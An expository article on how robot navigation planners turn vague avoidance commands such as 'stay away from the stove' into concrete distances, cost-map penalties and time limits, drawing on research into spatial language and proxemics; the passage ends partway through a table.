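# How robot planners decide the distance and duration of "stay away" commands

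## What "stay away from the stove" leaves a robot to decide

An avoidance command is an instruction in ordinary language to keep away from an object, a place or a person, such as "stay away from the stove", "keep away from people" or "don't go under the desk". People rarely include a distance or a duration when they give each other such commands, but a mobile robot needs both because its navigation software works in metres and seconds. The extent of the prohibition is how far it reaches in space and how long it lasts. The speaker has an intended extent, which is the one they would accept as what they meant if someone showed it to them. The robot may use a different extent, since its numbers may come from a programmer's default, a language model's guess, or a setting that an engineer chose for some other purpose.

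### How a robot plans a path

In basic path planning, which involves no language, a robot estimates its position on a map, receives a goal, and needs a path, which is a sequence of positions that leads to the goal without hitting anything. A program called the planner computes the path, and another, the controller, turns it into wheel speeds. Nav2's *Navigation Concepts*, a documentation page for a widely used open-source navigation package, describes both programs and the cost map they use. A cost map is a regular two-dimensional grid that gives each cell a number, called its cost. Open floor has a low cost, floor close to a wall has a higher one, and the wall itself is impassable. The planner adds up the costs along each candidate path and looks for a low total. A soft cost discourages the planner from using a position, but the planner may still use it if the detour around it is long. A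 hard constraint is a condition that no accepted path may break.

Signed distance is another way to describe the same obstacles. For a point on the floor, it is the distance to the nearest surface of an object, and it is positive outside the object, zero at the surface, and negative inside. *GPU-Accelerated Polygonal Signed Distance Functions for Real-Time Collision Avoidance* (2026) defines a version for a whole robot, measured between an obstacle and the robot's footprint (its outline on the floor), so zero means they touch and a negative value means they overlap. For a round robot outside the obstacle, the two versions differ by exactly the robot's radius.

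An avoidance command then takes floor away from the planner. *Don't Do That!* (2025), a paper on generating constraints from instructions, puts this in set notation. Let $X$ be the free space and $l$ the sentence. A mapping $\phi$ turns the sentence into a set of forbidden positions $C = \phi(l)$, and the planner works in what remains:

$$X' = X \setminus C$$

The set $C$ is the keep-out region, and any goal inside it is removed along with the rest of the region. When a program builds $C$ by adding a fixed distance around an object, that distance is the margin. The difficult part is $\phi$, which has to turn a sentence with no numbers into a region with exact edges. The paper assumes a static world, so $C$ contains only positions, and the formula has no term for when the robot may enter the region again.

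Computing $\phi$ is a form of grounding, which means linking words to objects, regions, distances and times that a robot can measure. In recent systems, much of the grounding is done by a language model, a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and can answer questions, fill in forms and write code. A vision-language model also accepts images, so it can find the stove in a camera picture. A depth camera or laser scanner then measures the stove's position in metres, but it cannot measure what "away" means.

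### The open choices

"Stay away from the stove" gives a planner an action and an object. The planner also needs other details, such as how far away to stay and for how long, and the sentence allows several answers for each.

| What the planner needs | Some readings the sentence allows |
|---|---|
| Which object | the hob in use; the oven below it; a wood stove in the next room |
| Which part of the robot | its centre; its edge; a brush that sticks out |
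| From where on the object | the nearest surface; the middle; a hot pan handle over the edge |
| What distance | a hand's breadth; an arm's length; the width of the room |
| What shape of region | a band along the stove's outline; a circle; the whole cooking corner |
| How strict | never enter; enter if the detour is long enough |
| When it starts | at once; when the stove is on; when the camera first detects it |
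| When it ends | when cooking stops; when the stove is cool; never |
| What exceptions | none; a spill; a fire alarm; a nearly empty battery |

No published system has a field for each of these. In *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025), a language model fills in a form with five fields: the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance (the paper's term for the margin), a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. The form has no field for an end time or an exception. It suits instructions that give a distance, such as "keep 0.25 m away from cars". For "avoid the swimming pool", the model has to produce the distance itself.

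In *Natural-Language to Nav2*, Chae, Seo and colleagues (2026) designed a longer form for warehouses. It covers zones to keep closed, an optional duration or clock interval, penalties for zones that the robot should merely disfavour, an avoidance radius around people and forklifts, and rules that a fire alarm or a low battery can override. They included the extra fields because sensors can detect an obstruction but not how long it will last or who may pass anyway, whereas an operator may know, for example, that an aisle is closed for the shift.

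A zone in this system is a label for a shape someone has already drawn and stored in the map, so "avoid Zone A" leaves no distance to choose. Only the radius around people and forklifts has to be chosen with each command, and the software accepts anything from 0.1 to 10 m.

### A kitchen with a 1.2 m aisle

Suppose a round floor-cleaning robot with a radius of 0.25 m is working in a kitchen where the stove faces a counter across a 1.2 m aisle. Someone who is cooking tells it to stay away from the stove. The aisle is an ordinary width. *Kitchen Planning Guidelines* (2022), from the American kitchen and bath trade association NKBA, recommends at least 1.067 m for one cook and 1.219 m for several.

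Call the margin $d$. On the counter side, the robot's centre must keep 0.25 m away simply to avoid a collision. If the margin runs from the front of the stove to the robot's edge, the centre must stay $0.25 + d$ from the stove, and the strip of floor open to it has a width of

$$1.2 - 0.25 - (0.25 + d) = 0.7 - d.$$

If the margin runs to the robot's centre instead, the strip has a width of

$$1.2 - 0.25 - d = 0.95 - d,$$

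at least for margins of 0.25 m or more (below that, the robot's own body sets the limit). With a margin of 0.5 m the choice hardly matters, since the robot fits through either way. With 0.8 m it decides everything. Measuring to the edge gives a width of −0.1 m, so the aisle is closed. Measuring to the centre leaves 0.15 m, and the robot drives through. If the aisle is the only way to the far end of the kitchen, the far end stays dirty on one reading and gets cleaned on the other, with the same command and the same number in the file.

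Both readings are used in practice. The forbidden set of Feng and colleagues contains every state at which signed distance minus buffer is zero or less, and the formula has no term for the robot's body. Adding a margin to the footprint version of signed distance would give the edge reading. In Nav2, the reading can depend on whether inflation, a layer that spreads cost outward from obstacles, is enabled. Nav2's *Keepout Filter Parameters* warns that without inflation, some planners will keep the robot's centre out of a keep-out zone but let its extremities cross the line. An owner who draws a zone around the stove and misses that note may end up with the centre reading without knowing there was a choice.

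The point on the stove from which the software measures matters just as much. Suppose the stove is 0.6 m deep and the software draws a circle of radius 0.8 m around its middle. The circle reaches at most 0.5 m into the aisle, which leaves a strip 0.45 m wide for the robot's centre. Depending on how the software measures it, "0.8 m from the stove" can therefore close the aisle, leave a tight gap or leave enough room to pass comfortably.

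A distance such as 0.8 m might come from a software default or from safety advice for people. Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters* lists 0.55 m as the default radius around any obstacle within which routes are penalized. The U.S. Fire Administration's *fief cooking safety info card* tells people to keep children and pets at least 3 feet from a hot stove, and the National Fire Protection Association's *Kid Free Zone Marker* is a cut-out paper strip for measuring the same distance on the kitchen floor. Applied to the robot, 3 feet (0.914 m) closes the aisle if measured to the robot's edge and leaves just under 4 cm if measured to its centre. But that advice wasn't written for robot vacuums, so it would be odd to assume that the cook meant 3 feet.

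The fire card also has the condition that the stove is *hot*, so time matters. Suppose cooking ends at 18:40, the stove is cool at 19:10, and the robot cleans the kitchen floor at night. Half an hour is a realistic cooling time. A Hesta cooktop manual (2018) gives that figure for a zone that has run at full power for more than five minutes, and about ten minutes for one on the lowest level.

The restriction lifetime is the time from when a prohibition takes effect in the software to when the software removes it. If it ends at 18:40, the robot is allowed to drive up to a stove that will stay hot for another half hour. Whether that is a mistake depends on why the cook gave the command. A cook worried about the robot's plastic shell or a dangling cable meant 19:10, when the stove has cooled, while a cook tired of stepping over the robot meant 18:40, and arguably meant "stay away from me". If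 the lifetime has no end, the robot will also skip the strip in front of the stove every night, though that is probably the greasiest floor in the house. Few cooks would want this, but it follows from the literal command, which gives no end time. Temporal logics, which are formal languages with operators such as "always" and "until", can express any of these lifetimes exactly, but someone has to choose one first.

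The effects of these choices also depend on how strictly the planner enforces the ban. With a margin of 0.8 m to the robot's edge, a hard constraint closes the aisle, while a soft cost over the same region lets the robot through but penalizes that route. A soft ban does less damage if it lasts too long, but it also gives less protection around a hot stove.

### A short history

Programs turned phrases into planner settings before large language models existed. In the mid-2010s, they usually used a probabilistic graph to split a sentence into phrases, propose a meaning for each and search for the most probable combination. *Efficient Generation of Motion Plans from Attribute-Based Natural Language Instructions* (Park, Jia and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier versions in which each constraint could be on, inverted or absent, with no way to represent a distance as a continuous quantity.

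Their own system, for a robot arm, added continuous quantities to the graph: up to 22 numbers per command, including weights, positions and one constant that governs how fast a repulsion fades. In one demonstration the arm carries a soda can across a table towards a thin book that its depth sensor does not register as an obstacle. The user says "don't put it there", and the program adds a cost

$$\int_0^T \exp\left(-c\,\lVert p_{ee}(t) - p_r \rVert\right)dt,$$

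where $p_{ee}$ is the position of the robot's hand and $p_r$ a single point to avoid. Several choices from the table are visible in this one line. The distance runs from the hand, to a point. The ban is soft. It lasts from 0 to $T$, the length of the planned motion. And there is no margin, only the constant $c$: at a distance of $1/c$ the cost has dropped to about 37 per cent of its peak, so $c$ does the work that a number of metres would do elsewhere.

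Park and colleagues set these parameters by hand in the program that generated the training data. In a simulated object-picking task, the arm completed 5 of 10 trials with 1,000 training samples and all 10 with 10,000 or more. This is good evidence that the graph learned to reproduce its training parameters, but it doesn't show whether those parameters match what speakers mean, because the paper measures success, duration and smoothness and never compares the distance kept with the distance a person wanted.

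A year later, in *Safe Navigation with Human Instructions in Complex Scenes*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2018) moved to a wheeled robot and to commands such as "go to the restaurant and you know, keep away from people". They dropped the probabilistic graph and used a neural network to classify each phrase as goal, constraint or filler. It classified 96 per cent of 300 test phrases correctly. An object detector then looks for the object mentioned in the constraint. Once the camera detects the object, the software reduces it to one point, using the average depth of its pixels, and marks every cell within a radius $a$ of that point as an obstacle.

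The paper gives no value for $a$. It also doesn't specify when the ban ends, and the start depends on when the object comes into view, so the ban would not yet cover a stove behind the robot. Its sample instructions include "don't collide with people" and "keep away from people". Most speakers would mean different things by these, but the system extracts the same constraint from both, with "people" as the object, and the formula for the circle doesn't depend on the verb. The experiments do show that constraints change the route. In one test with a fixed goal, the path grew from 2.83 m with no constraints to 3.52 m with six. The paper does not examine whether the robot stayed as far from people as instructed.

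From 2023 on, large language models took over the task of turning sentences into constraints, beginning with systems such as VoxPoser, in which a model writes code that fills a three-dimensional cost map. *Don't Do That!* has a model write Python functions that test whether a position is forbidden. Feng and colleagues have a model fill in a form and send its contents to a safety filter, a program that checks each motion command and changes any that would break a constraint. *NORM-Nav* (2026) builds a cost map with separate layers for speed limits and for which side of an object to pass on.

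These systems can handle far more varied wording than a phrase classifier from 2018 could, but they still need a source for the distance and duration. Even the warehouse system of Chae and colleagues, which has a duration field, makes it optional. If an operator says only "avoid Zone A", the ban applies to the current mission and ends when a new mission arrives that doesn't include it.

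## What distance people mean by "near" and "away"

Whether 0.8 m is a good margin for the stove depends on what the cook meant, and the cook probably had no number in mind. But people agree fairly well on which positions count as near an object. Psychologists have measured this agreement, mostly using shapes on a screen or photographs. Robotics researchers have measured a related distance, at which people stop an approaching robot. Researchers have studied the command "stay away from" much less, so the human standard for it has to come largely from these two kinds of study.

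### Why the words have no exact edge

"Near" is a gradable word, like "tall" or "hot". It applies to a greater or lesser degree, so it needs a threshold before it can be true or false of something. The threshold depends on the context of the conversation, which is why a tall jockey can be shorter than a short basketball player. "Near" is also vague, which means that the threshold has no exact position even once the context is fixed. A robot touching the oven door is near the stove and a robot at the far end of the hall is not, but no single centimetre between those positions marks the change. In the borderline cases in the middle, two competent speakers can disagree without either being wrong.

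The linguist Annette Herskovits put this into a definition, which Hund and Plumert (2007) quote in their work on how children learn the word "by". One object is near another if the distance between them is at most some threshold, and the threshold "is an implicit variable whose value is contextually determined". In symbols,

$$\text{near}(x, y) \iff \text{dist}(x, y) \le \theta_c,$$

where $\theta_c$ is the threshold in context $c$. This looks just like a robot's margin. The difference is the subscript, because a number in a settings file stays the same when the context changes. In an earlier paper, Herskovits, in *On the Spatial Uses of Prepositions*, described the hope that a program could pick the right preposition from the shapes and positions of the objects alone. She presented it as an idea that appeals at first glance, and the experiments below give good reasons to doubt it.

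If "away from" means "not near", the borderline cases of "near" are also borderline cases of obeying the command. Supervaluation, a well-known treatment of vagueness, counts a statement as true only if it holds for every threshold that competent speakers could accept. Suppose, for illustration, that these thresholds run from 0.3 to 1 m for the stove. A robot more than 1 m away then definitely obeys the command, and one within 0.3 m definitely breaks it. In the 1.2 m aisle, a robot 0.5 m wide can get its edge at most 0.7 m from the stove, so every trip through the aisle is borderline at best. A planner with a hard constraint must still allow or forbid those trips, and the meaning of "near" doesn't settle which. Knowing whether the cook would mind a dirty floor more than a robot underfoot could help.

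### Experiments on "near"

Logan and Sadler published the best-known measurements in 1996. They showed people a picture with an O at the centre of an invisible seven-by-seven grid and an X in one of the other cells. People rated how well a sentence such as "The X is near to the O" described the picture, from 1 (bad) to 9 (good). *Spatial Prepositions in Context* (Costello and Kelleher, 2006) reproduces the whole grid of mean ratings, which is called a spatial template. Along the row through the O, the cells directly beside it scored 8.52 and 7.90, those two cells away 5.91 and 6.13, and those three cells away 4.47 and 4.46. The corner cells averaged about 1.9.

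The ratings show no sharp drop that would mark where "near" ends, so a keep-out region based on them needs a chosen cutoff. With a cutoff of 5, the midpoint of the scale, "near" would end after the second cell along that row. With a cutoff of 4, it would include the third, and the ratings give no reason to prefer either cutoff. The mean ratings could be smooth because each person's sense of "near" fades gradually, or because each person has a fairly sharp threshold and the thresholds differ. In the second case, a household robot with one owner could learn that person's threshold.

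Distance to the object is only part of the story, as Costello and Kelleher's own experiment shows. Twelve people rated sentences such as "the circle is near the triangle" on a scale from 0 to 9, for 48 pictures. In most pictures a third shape, the distractor, stood at a fixed distance from the shape that served as the landmark. Its presence lowered the ratings even when it stood on the far side of the landmark, and it lowered them more when it was close to the shape whose position people were judging. The best description of the results was

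$$\text{prox}(T, L) \approx -\text{dist}(T, L) + \text{dist}(T, D),$$

where $T$ is the target (the shape being located), $L$ the landmark and $D$ the distractor. With distance to the landmark alone, the correlation with people's ratings averaged about 0.93 across the seven distractor positions. The extra term raised it to about 0.99. Each of those correlations rests on only six average ratings, so the direction of the effect is more convincing than the exact figures.

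In the kitchen, this would make a robot half a metre from the stove and right beside the fridge less "near the stove" than one at the same distance on open floor. But it would be strange if the fridge also let the robot stand closer to the stove when a cook says "stay away from the stove". The cook isn't asking where the robot is, and the fridge doesn't change the heat or the grease. Ratings of descriptions are therefore only limited evidence about commands.

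When people estimate the distance in a description such as "the X is near the Y", they also give larger figures for larger objects, whether they estimate from centre to centre or from edge to edge. "Near the stove" should therefore cover a greater distance than "near the kettle", and a single default margin will be wrong for at least one of them.

The setting has an even larger effect. In *Impact of Scale on the Perception of Proximity as Represented in Latvian*, Zariņa, Šķilters and colleagues (2023) showed 25 adults 48 photographs of everyday scenes, such as a ball and an electricity pole, or a pen and a notebook. Participants rated how well five Latvian distance words fit each scene, from 1 (not appropriate) to 5 (appropriate). In large-scale scenes, "near" scored 4.1 to 4.3 when the objects were 5 to 6 m apart, but only 2.2 to 2.8 when they were about 30 cm apart. In small-scale scenes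 without people, "near" scored 4.1 to 4.2 at a similar distance of 20 to 25 cm.

"Near" scored low at 30 cm because it sounded too weak beside the more exact "at", which people rated between 4.8 and 5.0 in the same pictures. The low scores don't mean that people considered 30 cm far. If a programmer built a keep-out region from such ratings, it would be a ring with a hole in the middle, and the robot could stop right against the oven door. In a prohibition, "near" covers the closest positions too, so "don't go near the stove" also rules out leaning on it.

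Zariņa and colleagues also ran two experiments with pairs of circles, one in which 105 adults described the pictures in their own words and one in which 92 adults rated words they were given. People treated the circles much as they treated small scenes. Results from shapes on a screen, including Logan and Sadler's, may therefore apply better to objects on a table than to a robot in a room.

Whether a planner measures to the robot's centre or to its edge can determine whether the kitchen aisle is open or closed, and one study bears on that choice. *IDEALI* (2022), a study on locating connected devices, compared ten people's judgments of proximity with those of an algorithm. The algorithm agreed with 32 of 155 answers when it used distances between the centres of objects, and with 69 when it used distances between their edges. With a further rule added, the figures were 22 and 45 out of 49.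 Edges did about twice as well both times, which suggests that a circle drawn around the middle of the stove is a poor model of what people mean. However, ten people is a small sample, and even with edges the algorithm failed to match more than half of the 155 answers.

### How close people let a robot come

Proxemics, the study of how people use the space around them, is the literature most relevant to "keep away from people." Its founder, the anthropologist Edward Hall, described four zones around a person: intimate (up to 0.45 m), personal (up to 1.2 m), social (up to 3.6 m) and public (beyond 3.6 m). Hall stressed that preferred spacing depends on situation and culture (Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados, 2026, *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots*), but many robotics papers treat his figures as constants. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian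 Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) notes that the zones for encounters between people differ from those for encounters with robots, and that distance is not the only source of discomfort.

*Preferred Distance in Human–Drone Interaction* reports that strangers are comfortable about 1 m apart when one asks the other for directions, and that people keep 50 to 100 cm from a small humanoid robot 121 cm tall. These are averages for particular tasks, and results from individual experiments can vary considerably with what the researchers asked.

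Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances*, had 32 people walk down a corridor while a humanoid robot came the other way and passed them at a distance between 50 and 130 cm. After each pass, people rated their comfort on a seven-point scale. The mean rose from 4.12 at 50 cm to 6.65 at 110 cm, and from 90 cm on, one more step of 10 cm made no significant difference. The researchers fitted the curve

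$$C(d) = 1 + a_0\left(1 - e^{-d^2 / 2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $C$ is comfort, $d$ the passing distance, $a_0$ the range of the ratings and $\sigma$ a width that sets how quickly comfort rises. To get a margin from this curve, somebody has to decide how much comfort is enough. Neggers and colleagues take a rating of 6 as an example, call the choice arbitrary, and obtain 80 cm. On the same curve, a rating of 5 would give about 61 cm and a rating of 6.5 about 1 m.

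The 80 cm is measured from the centre of the person to the centre of the robot, which leaves a gap of about 36 cm between their edges. An engineer who enters "80 cm" into software that measures from edge to edge more than doubles the clearance that the participants were rating. Comfort also depended on the order of the trials. Mean comfort was 5.64 when the robot passed closer with each trial and 6.19 when it passed further away with each trial, although both orders used the same set of distances.

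In *CALM*, Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) had a humanoid robot 1.18 m tall walk straight towards each of 41 seated people at 0.4 m/s. Each person clicked a mouse to stop it at the closest distance that still felt comfortable. The robot held its arms down or stretched them forward by 25, 35 or 45 cm. With the arms 45 cm forward, people stopped it about 31 to 36 cm farther away than with the arms down, so they allowed for most of the extension but not all of it. The size of the room (2.5 by 5 m or 5 by 5 m) had no detectable effect on where they stopped the robot, though it did affect their comfort.

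Gao and colleagues used the spread of stopping distances to calculate how far away the robot must stay so that 80 per cent of people would not yet have stopped it. The answer ranged from 0.88 to 1.47 m, depending on how the robot held its arms. In a worked example, a robot approaching to 1.10 m with its arms stretched out had more than a 20 per cent chance of being stopped, but it could stay within that limit by halting on the way to rearrange its arms. Any distance satisfies some people and annoys the rest, and unlike a single margin, this method makes the choice of share explicit. The method covers only people who sit still while a robot comes straight at them, so its distances don't show how closely a robot may pass someone in a corridor.

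In these laboratory studies, people knew that researchers were watching how they reacted to a robot. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues instead analysed recordings from real public places in Switzerland, the United States and South Korea. The largest part of their evidence came from pedestrian zones in Lausanne, where people left about 0.23 m more room around the robot than around other pedestrians when the area was not crowded, and about 0.05 m more when it was. The difference grew roughly in proportion to the robot's speed. The robot in Lausanne was a mobility vehicle carrying a person, so people may have left some of the extra room because of the rider or the vehicle's size. They might leave more or less room around an empty delivery robot.

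Other experiments mostly agree on speed. Neggers and colleagues found in a second experiment, with an industrial robot, that higher speeds lowered comfort and that people liked being overtaken less than being passed head-on. *Bridging Requirements, Planning, and Evaluation*, a review of social robot navigation, cites one study in which approach speeds of about 0.25 to 0.4 m/s were the most comfortable and speeds above 1 m/s were uncomfortable, but also one in which people found a robot more trustworthy at 1 m/s than at 0.4 m/s. In another study from the review, seated people accepted shorter stopping distances than walking people did. In *The Influence of Distance and Lateral Offset of Follow Me Robots* (Siebert, Klein and colleagues, 2020), a robot followed 18 people, who generally preferred it to stay in Hall's social zone, further back than where many people stop an approaching robot.

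Experience with robots seems to shorten the distance people want. Wojcikiewicz and colleagues cite a study in which people who had already met the robot let it come closer. If that holds in homes, a margin that suits a family in the first week will be too wide by the third month. The evidence on robot size is weaker. *SensHRPS* (2025) suggests that a tall, very human-like robot may increase the distance people want, but describes earlier findings on distance as inconsistent. A meta-analysis of 27 studies, which Wojcikiewicz and colleagues summarize, found small or inconsistent effects for gender, broad type of appearance, and whether the person or the robot approaches. The data behind such meta-analyses are rough. For *How much distance do humans keep towards robots?* (2020), Leichtmann and Nitsch had to get some figures by email and estimate others from graphs in published articles.

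The gaps are large enough to matter for a floor robot. Nahum, Edan and Oron-Gilad (2026), in *Advancing a taxonomy of proxemics for socially aware robot navigation*, reviewed 39 experimental papers from 2020 to 2025. Thirty took place in laboratories and 22 varied a single factor. Only one examined the robot's height, only one recorded previous experience with robots, and none treated culture as a variable. The reviewers conclude that no single shape of personal space fits all situations. Whether the space is circular is also unsettled. The drone paper reports a circle for encounters between people, but *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* found that the region is not circular when a robot passes, and that people were less comfortable when the robot passed behind them.

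For "keep away from people", published distances from roughly 0.4 to 1.5 m all have some support, depending on the robot, the task and which points the distance is measured between. Most come from robots at least as tall as a seated person. A low, flat robot vacuum may need a much smaller distance, or may annoy people in ways that distance does not capture. The published distances apply to "stay away from the stove" only if the cook meant "stay away from me".

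### The purpose behind the command

Costello and Kelleher mention in passing that "near" means something different for a bomb than for other objects of the same size. The geometry is the same, but the harm differs. This suggests a possible explanation for much of the variation above. People give avoidance commands to prevent something from happening, and the area they want avoided is the set of positions from which it could happen. On this view, the cook doesn't need a number in mind, because the purpose of the command and the facts of the kitchen determine one.

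The shape of the region, as well as its size, depends on the purpose of the command. If the purpose is to avoid heat, the region follows the hot surfaces and shrinks as they cool. If it is to avoid spilled oil, the region is the wet patch of floor plus the few centimetres the wheels need to miss it, though the patch may run under the counter, well away from the stove. If "Stay away from the nursery" is meant to keep noise from a sleeping child, walls matter more than distance. A robot 2 m away behind a closed door may disturb the child less than one 5 m away in an open hallway. If the reason is privacy and the robot carries a camera, the region contains every position with a line of sight into the room. No margin around an object can produce this region, because it can include a spot far down the corridor while excluding one right against the outer wall.

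The stove is a good test of the argument because its condition can change while the wording of the command stays the same. If the stove is hot and the cook is worried about the robot's plastic shell, the main risk is a hot oven door, because the burners are about 0.9 m up, far above a robot 10 cm tall. The region to avoid is then presumably close to the door, though physical models would be needed to determine how far the heat reaches. If the cook is instead afraid of tripping over the robot while carrying a pan of boiling water, the region is wherever the cook stands and steps, which is more or less the whole width of a 1.2 m aisle. The robot may therefore have to avoid either a narrow strip or the whole aisle at the same stove temperature, depending on what worries the cook.

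When the stove is cold, the heat region disappears. The tripping region also disappears if the cook has left, but it remains if someone is making a salad at the counter. A ban meant to keep the robot out of spilled oil lasts until somebody wipes the floor, whether the stove is hot or cold.

If a pan handle sticks out 15 cm over the aisle, a cost map that projects everything the camera sees onto the floor moves the front of the stove forward by 15 cm, and the strip open to the robot's centre narrows from $0.7 - d$ to $0.55 - d$. With a margin of 0.6 m, the original 10 cm strip disappears. Yet the flat robot passes under the handle with most of a metre to spare, so the handle is irrelevant to the robot's own safety. For a tall robot with an arm, the handle would matter more than anything else in the kitchen, because one bump could tip the pan. Consistent with this, Gao and colleagues' participants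 kept a greater distance from a robot when its arms could reach them, even though its body stayed the same. Whether a protruding part should count depends on the purpose of keeping away, but the rule "measure from the nearest edge", which did well in the *IDEALI* comparison, always counts it.

The listener often cannot know the purpose of a command. A cook who says "Stay away from the stove" may be worried about heat damaging the robot's shell, worried about tripping, irritated by the noise, or all three, or may be speaking out of habit. Knowing the purpose also doesn't fully determine the distance. If the reason is heat, the robot still needs to know how warm its shell may get, and if the reason is tripping, it needs to know how much risk the cook accepts. "Too warm" and "too risky" are vague too, but this is some progress, since a manufacturer can specify a maximum temperature for plastic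 but not what a cook means by "away".

The usual reply is that speakers and listeners share enough knowledge to work out the distance. Clark and Murphy (1982) argue in *Audience design in meaning and reference* that people design what they say for a particular listener. If Anne mentions "the man I met yesterday" to Pierre, she needs good reason to believe he can work out which man she means from their common ground, the knowledge and beliefs they mutually take for granted. The same should hold for distances. A cook who tells an adult guest to "stay away from the stove" leaves out the distance because the guest can see the steam and the crowded aisle and will judge correctly how far away to stay. If the cook had an unusual reason, such as wet paint on the skirting board beside the oven, the guest would expect them to mention it.

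This reply works well for people who know each other but less well for a robot. In Clark and Murphy's example, the listener only has to identify which man Anne means, whereas a robot that has identified the right purpose still has to turn it into a region. More importantly, common ground has to be mutual, so the cook must be right about what the robot knows. A cook who wrongly assumes that it can feel the heat or remember last week's spill will leave out the information it lacks. Sensors can detect some of the context, such as whether the stove is on, whether someone is standing at it, and whether the floor is wet. That is often enough to rule out some purposes, since an empty kitchen with a cold stove excludes both heat and tripping. While dinner is cooking, though, a camera can't distinguish a cook who is worried that heat will damage the robot's shell from one who is tired of stepping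 over it, and only one of them would mind if the robot slipped past along the counter.

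## Cost maps: distance as a trade-off

People's ratings of "near" decrease gradually with distance, and the values in a cost map can decrease in the same way. With a soft cost around the stove, the robot keeps some distance from it, but often nobody has chosen that distance. It results from several settings together, most of which have nothing to do with the words of the command.

### From the sentence to the route

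When the cook says "stay away from the stove", a typical system works through five steps.

1. A language model reads the sentence and picks out the object (the stove) and what to do about it (avoid it).
2. A vision model and a depth sensor locate the stove on the map.
3. A program raises the cost of the cells around that position. It needs a height for the cost, a radius, and a rule for how the cost falls off towards the edge.
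4. The program combines this layer with others, such as a layer for walls or one that draws the robot towards its goal.
5. A search algorithm looks for the cheapest path across the combined grid. A common choice is A*, which finds the cheapest path on the grid if there is any path at all.

The command settles the first step and helps with the second, but it supplies none of the numbers for the third.

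The fourth step also affects the distance. If the program adds the layers together, a strong pull towards the goal can outweigh the stove's penalty. If it keeps only the highest value in each cell, a higher penalty for a nearby wall replaces the stove's penalty. Some systems instead multiply scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means good floor, so a zero in any layer makes the cell's combined score zero.

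The controller that turns the finished path into wheel speeds makes its own trade-offs, so the robot may not follow the path exactly. One controller in Nav2 has a default weight of 20 for avoiding near collisions and a separate weight of 1.5 for generally preferring lower-cost areas. By default, it also reads the cost at a single point instead of under the robot's whole outline. These defaults are the same for every object in the kitchen and don't change when the cook tells the robot to stay away from the stove.

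### The price of a detour

Suppose the robot has to reach the far end of the kitchen. The direct route is 4 m long, and 1 m of it runs through the stove zone, the area where the command has raised the cost. The way round through the dining room is 6 m long and stays clear of the zone. Ordinary floor costs 1 per metre, and floor in the zone costs an extra $c$ per metre. The direct route then costs $4 + c$ and the detour costs 6, so the planner takes the detour only if

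$$4 + c > 6, \quad \text{that is,} \quad c > 2.$$

With $c = 3$, the robot goes through the dining room. If somebody shuts the dining-room door, the shortest way round becomes 10 m. The detour then costs 10 while the direct route still costs 7, so the robot drives past the stove, even though the cook hasn't changed the command and the stove is just as hot.

In general, the planner takes the detour if

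$$c > \frac{L_{\text{detour}} - L_{\text{direct}}}{\ell},$$

where the two $L$s are the lengths of the routes and $\ell$ is the length of the direct route that lies inside the zone. Widening the zone therefore has much the same effect as raising the cost. If the zone covers 2 m of the direct route instead of 1 m, any $c$ above 1 is enough to make the robot take the 6 m detour.

The number $c$ sets how much further the planner will drive to avoid passing near the stove. At $c = 3$, it will drive up to 3 m further to avoid 1 m beside the stove. A cook who says "stay away" has probably never thought about this trade-off, and it would be hard to work out a value for $c$ from the command.

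On open floor the planner can also choose how wide to swing. Suppose a straight route would touch the corner of a cooking island halfway along, and the planner can bend the route so that it passes the corner at a distance $y$. If each half of the route is $L$ metres long, the bend adds about $y^2/L$ metres. Suppose also that the penalty for passing depends only on the closest distance, starts at $a$ and fades over a length $s$. (A real planner adds up the penalty along the whole path, but the simpler version shows the pattern.) The planner then minimizes

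$$\frac{y^2}{L} + a\,e^{-y/s}.$$

| Settings | Distance at which the robot passes |
|---|---|
| 4 m route, $a = 1$, $s = 0.3$ m | 0.54 m |
| Penalty twice as high ($a = 2$) | 0.68 m |
| Penalty fades half as fast ($s = 0.6$ m) | 0.61 m |
| Route twice as long (8 m) | 0.68 m |

Doubling the length of the route has the same effect as doubling the penalty, because a sidestep of a given width adds less distance to a longer route. A robot that starts further away therefore passes the island at a greater distance, even with the same settings.

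### A radius written by a language model

*VoxPoser* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known system in which a language model builds the cost map. It controls a robot arm at a table and divides the space above the table into a grid of 100 by 100 by 100 small cubes, called voxels. The language model, GPT-4, receives an instruction such as "open the top drawer and watch out for the vase" and writes a short Python program. The program calls vision tools to find the drawer handle and the vase, then fills one map with values that attract the gripper and another with values that repel it.

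GPT-4 can call a function that takes a position, a radius in centimetres and a value, and writes that value into every voxel within the radius. The model turns "Watch out for the vase" into a distance when it chooses the radius. A Gaussian filter then blurs the avoidance map. At a flat edge, the blur leaves half the value on the edge itself, 16 per cent at one standard deviation outside it and about 2 per cent at two. The planner therefore works with a region that has no sharp edge, even though the code specifies an exact radius.

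The planner normalizes the two maps and combines them with a weight of 2 for attraction and 1 for avoidance. It then looks for a path by greedy search, repeatedly taking the best next step without comparing complete routes the way the detour calculation does. The planner does this five times a second, and the arm carries out only the first step of each path.

GPT-4 chooses the radius, and the researchers chose the blur and the weights. They also put 5 to 20 worked examples into each prompt, and a language model tends to follow its examples, so the researchers may have influenced the radius too. The height of the penalty probably matters less than it seems, because if normalization scales each map to the same maximum, giving a lone vase a value of 1 or 100 makes no difference. Because the generated code stays the same throughout a task, the radius does too, even if someone moves the vase and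 the avoided region moves with it.

Huang and colleagues plan only the gripper's path and mention this as a limitation. The arm's elbow could in principle swing through the region the gripper avoids. That would be a serious problem for a cook who says "stay away from the pan".

In a test with a real arm, the instruction was "move to the top of [one object] while staying away from [another]", with everyday objects such as a mug, an apple or headphones. The arm succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, and in 8 of 10 when the researchers disturbed it or moved the objects. A comparison system, in which the language model could only call ready-made movements, failed every trial. This is good evidence that a generated cost map can route an arm around a named object. We can learn little from it about distance, since the paper doesn't specify how close the gripper could come and still succeed.

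The simulated tests had one task with a stated distance, "move to the [position] while staying at least [distance] cm from the [object]". The system completed 85 per cent of trials with distances and objects of the kind that appeared in its prompts, and 90 per cent with new ones. In another task, the arm had to push a block to a position "while staying away from" an obstacle, and the system completed 45 and 55 per cent of trials, respectively. The lack of a stated distance may not fully explain the lower rates, because the second task also required the arm to move a block rather than only itself.

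| | Distance stated | "Staying away from" |
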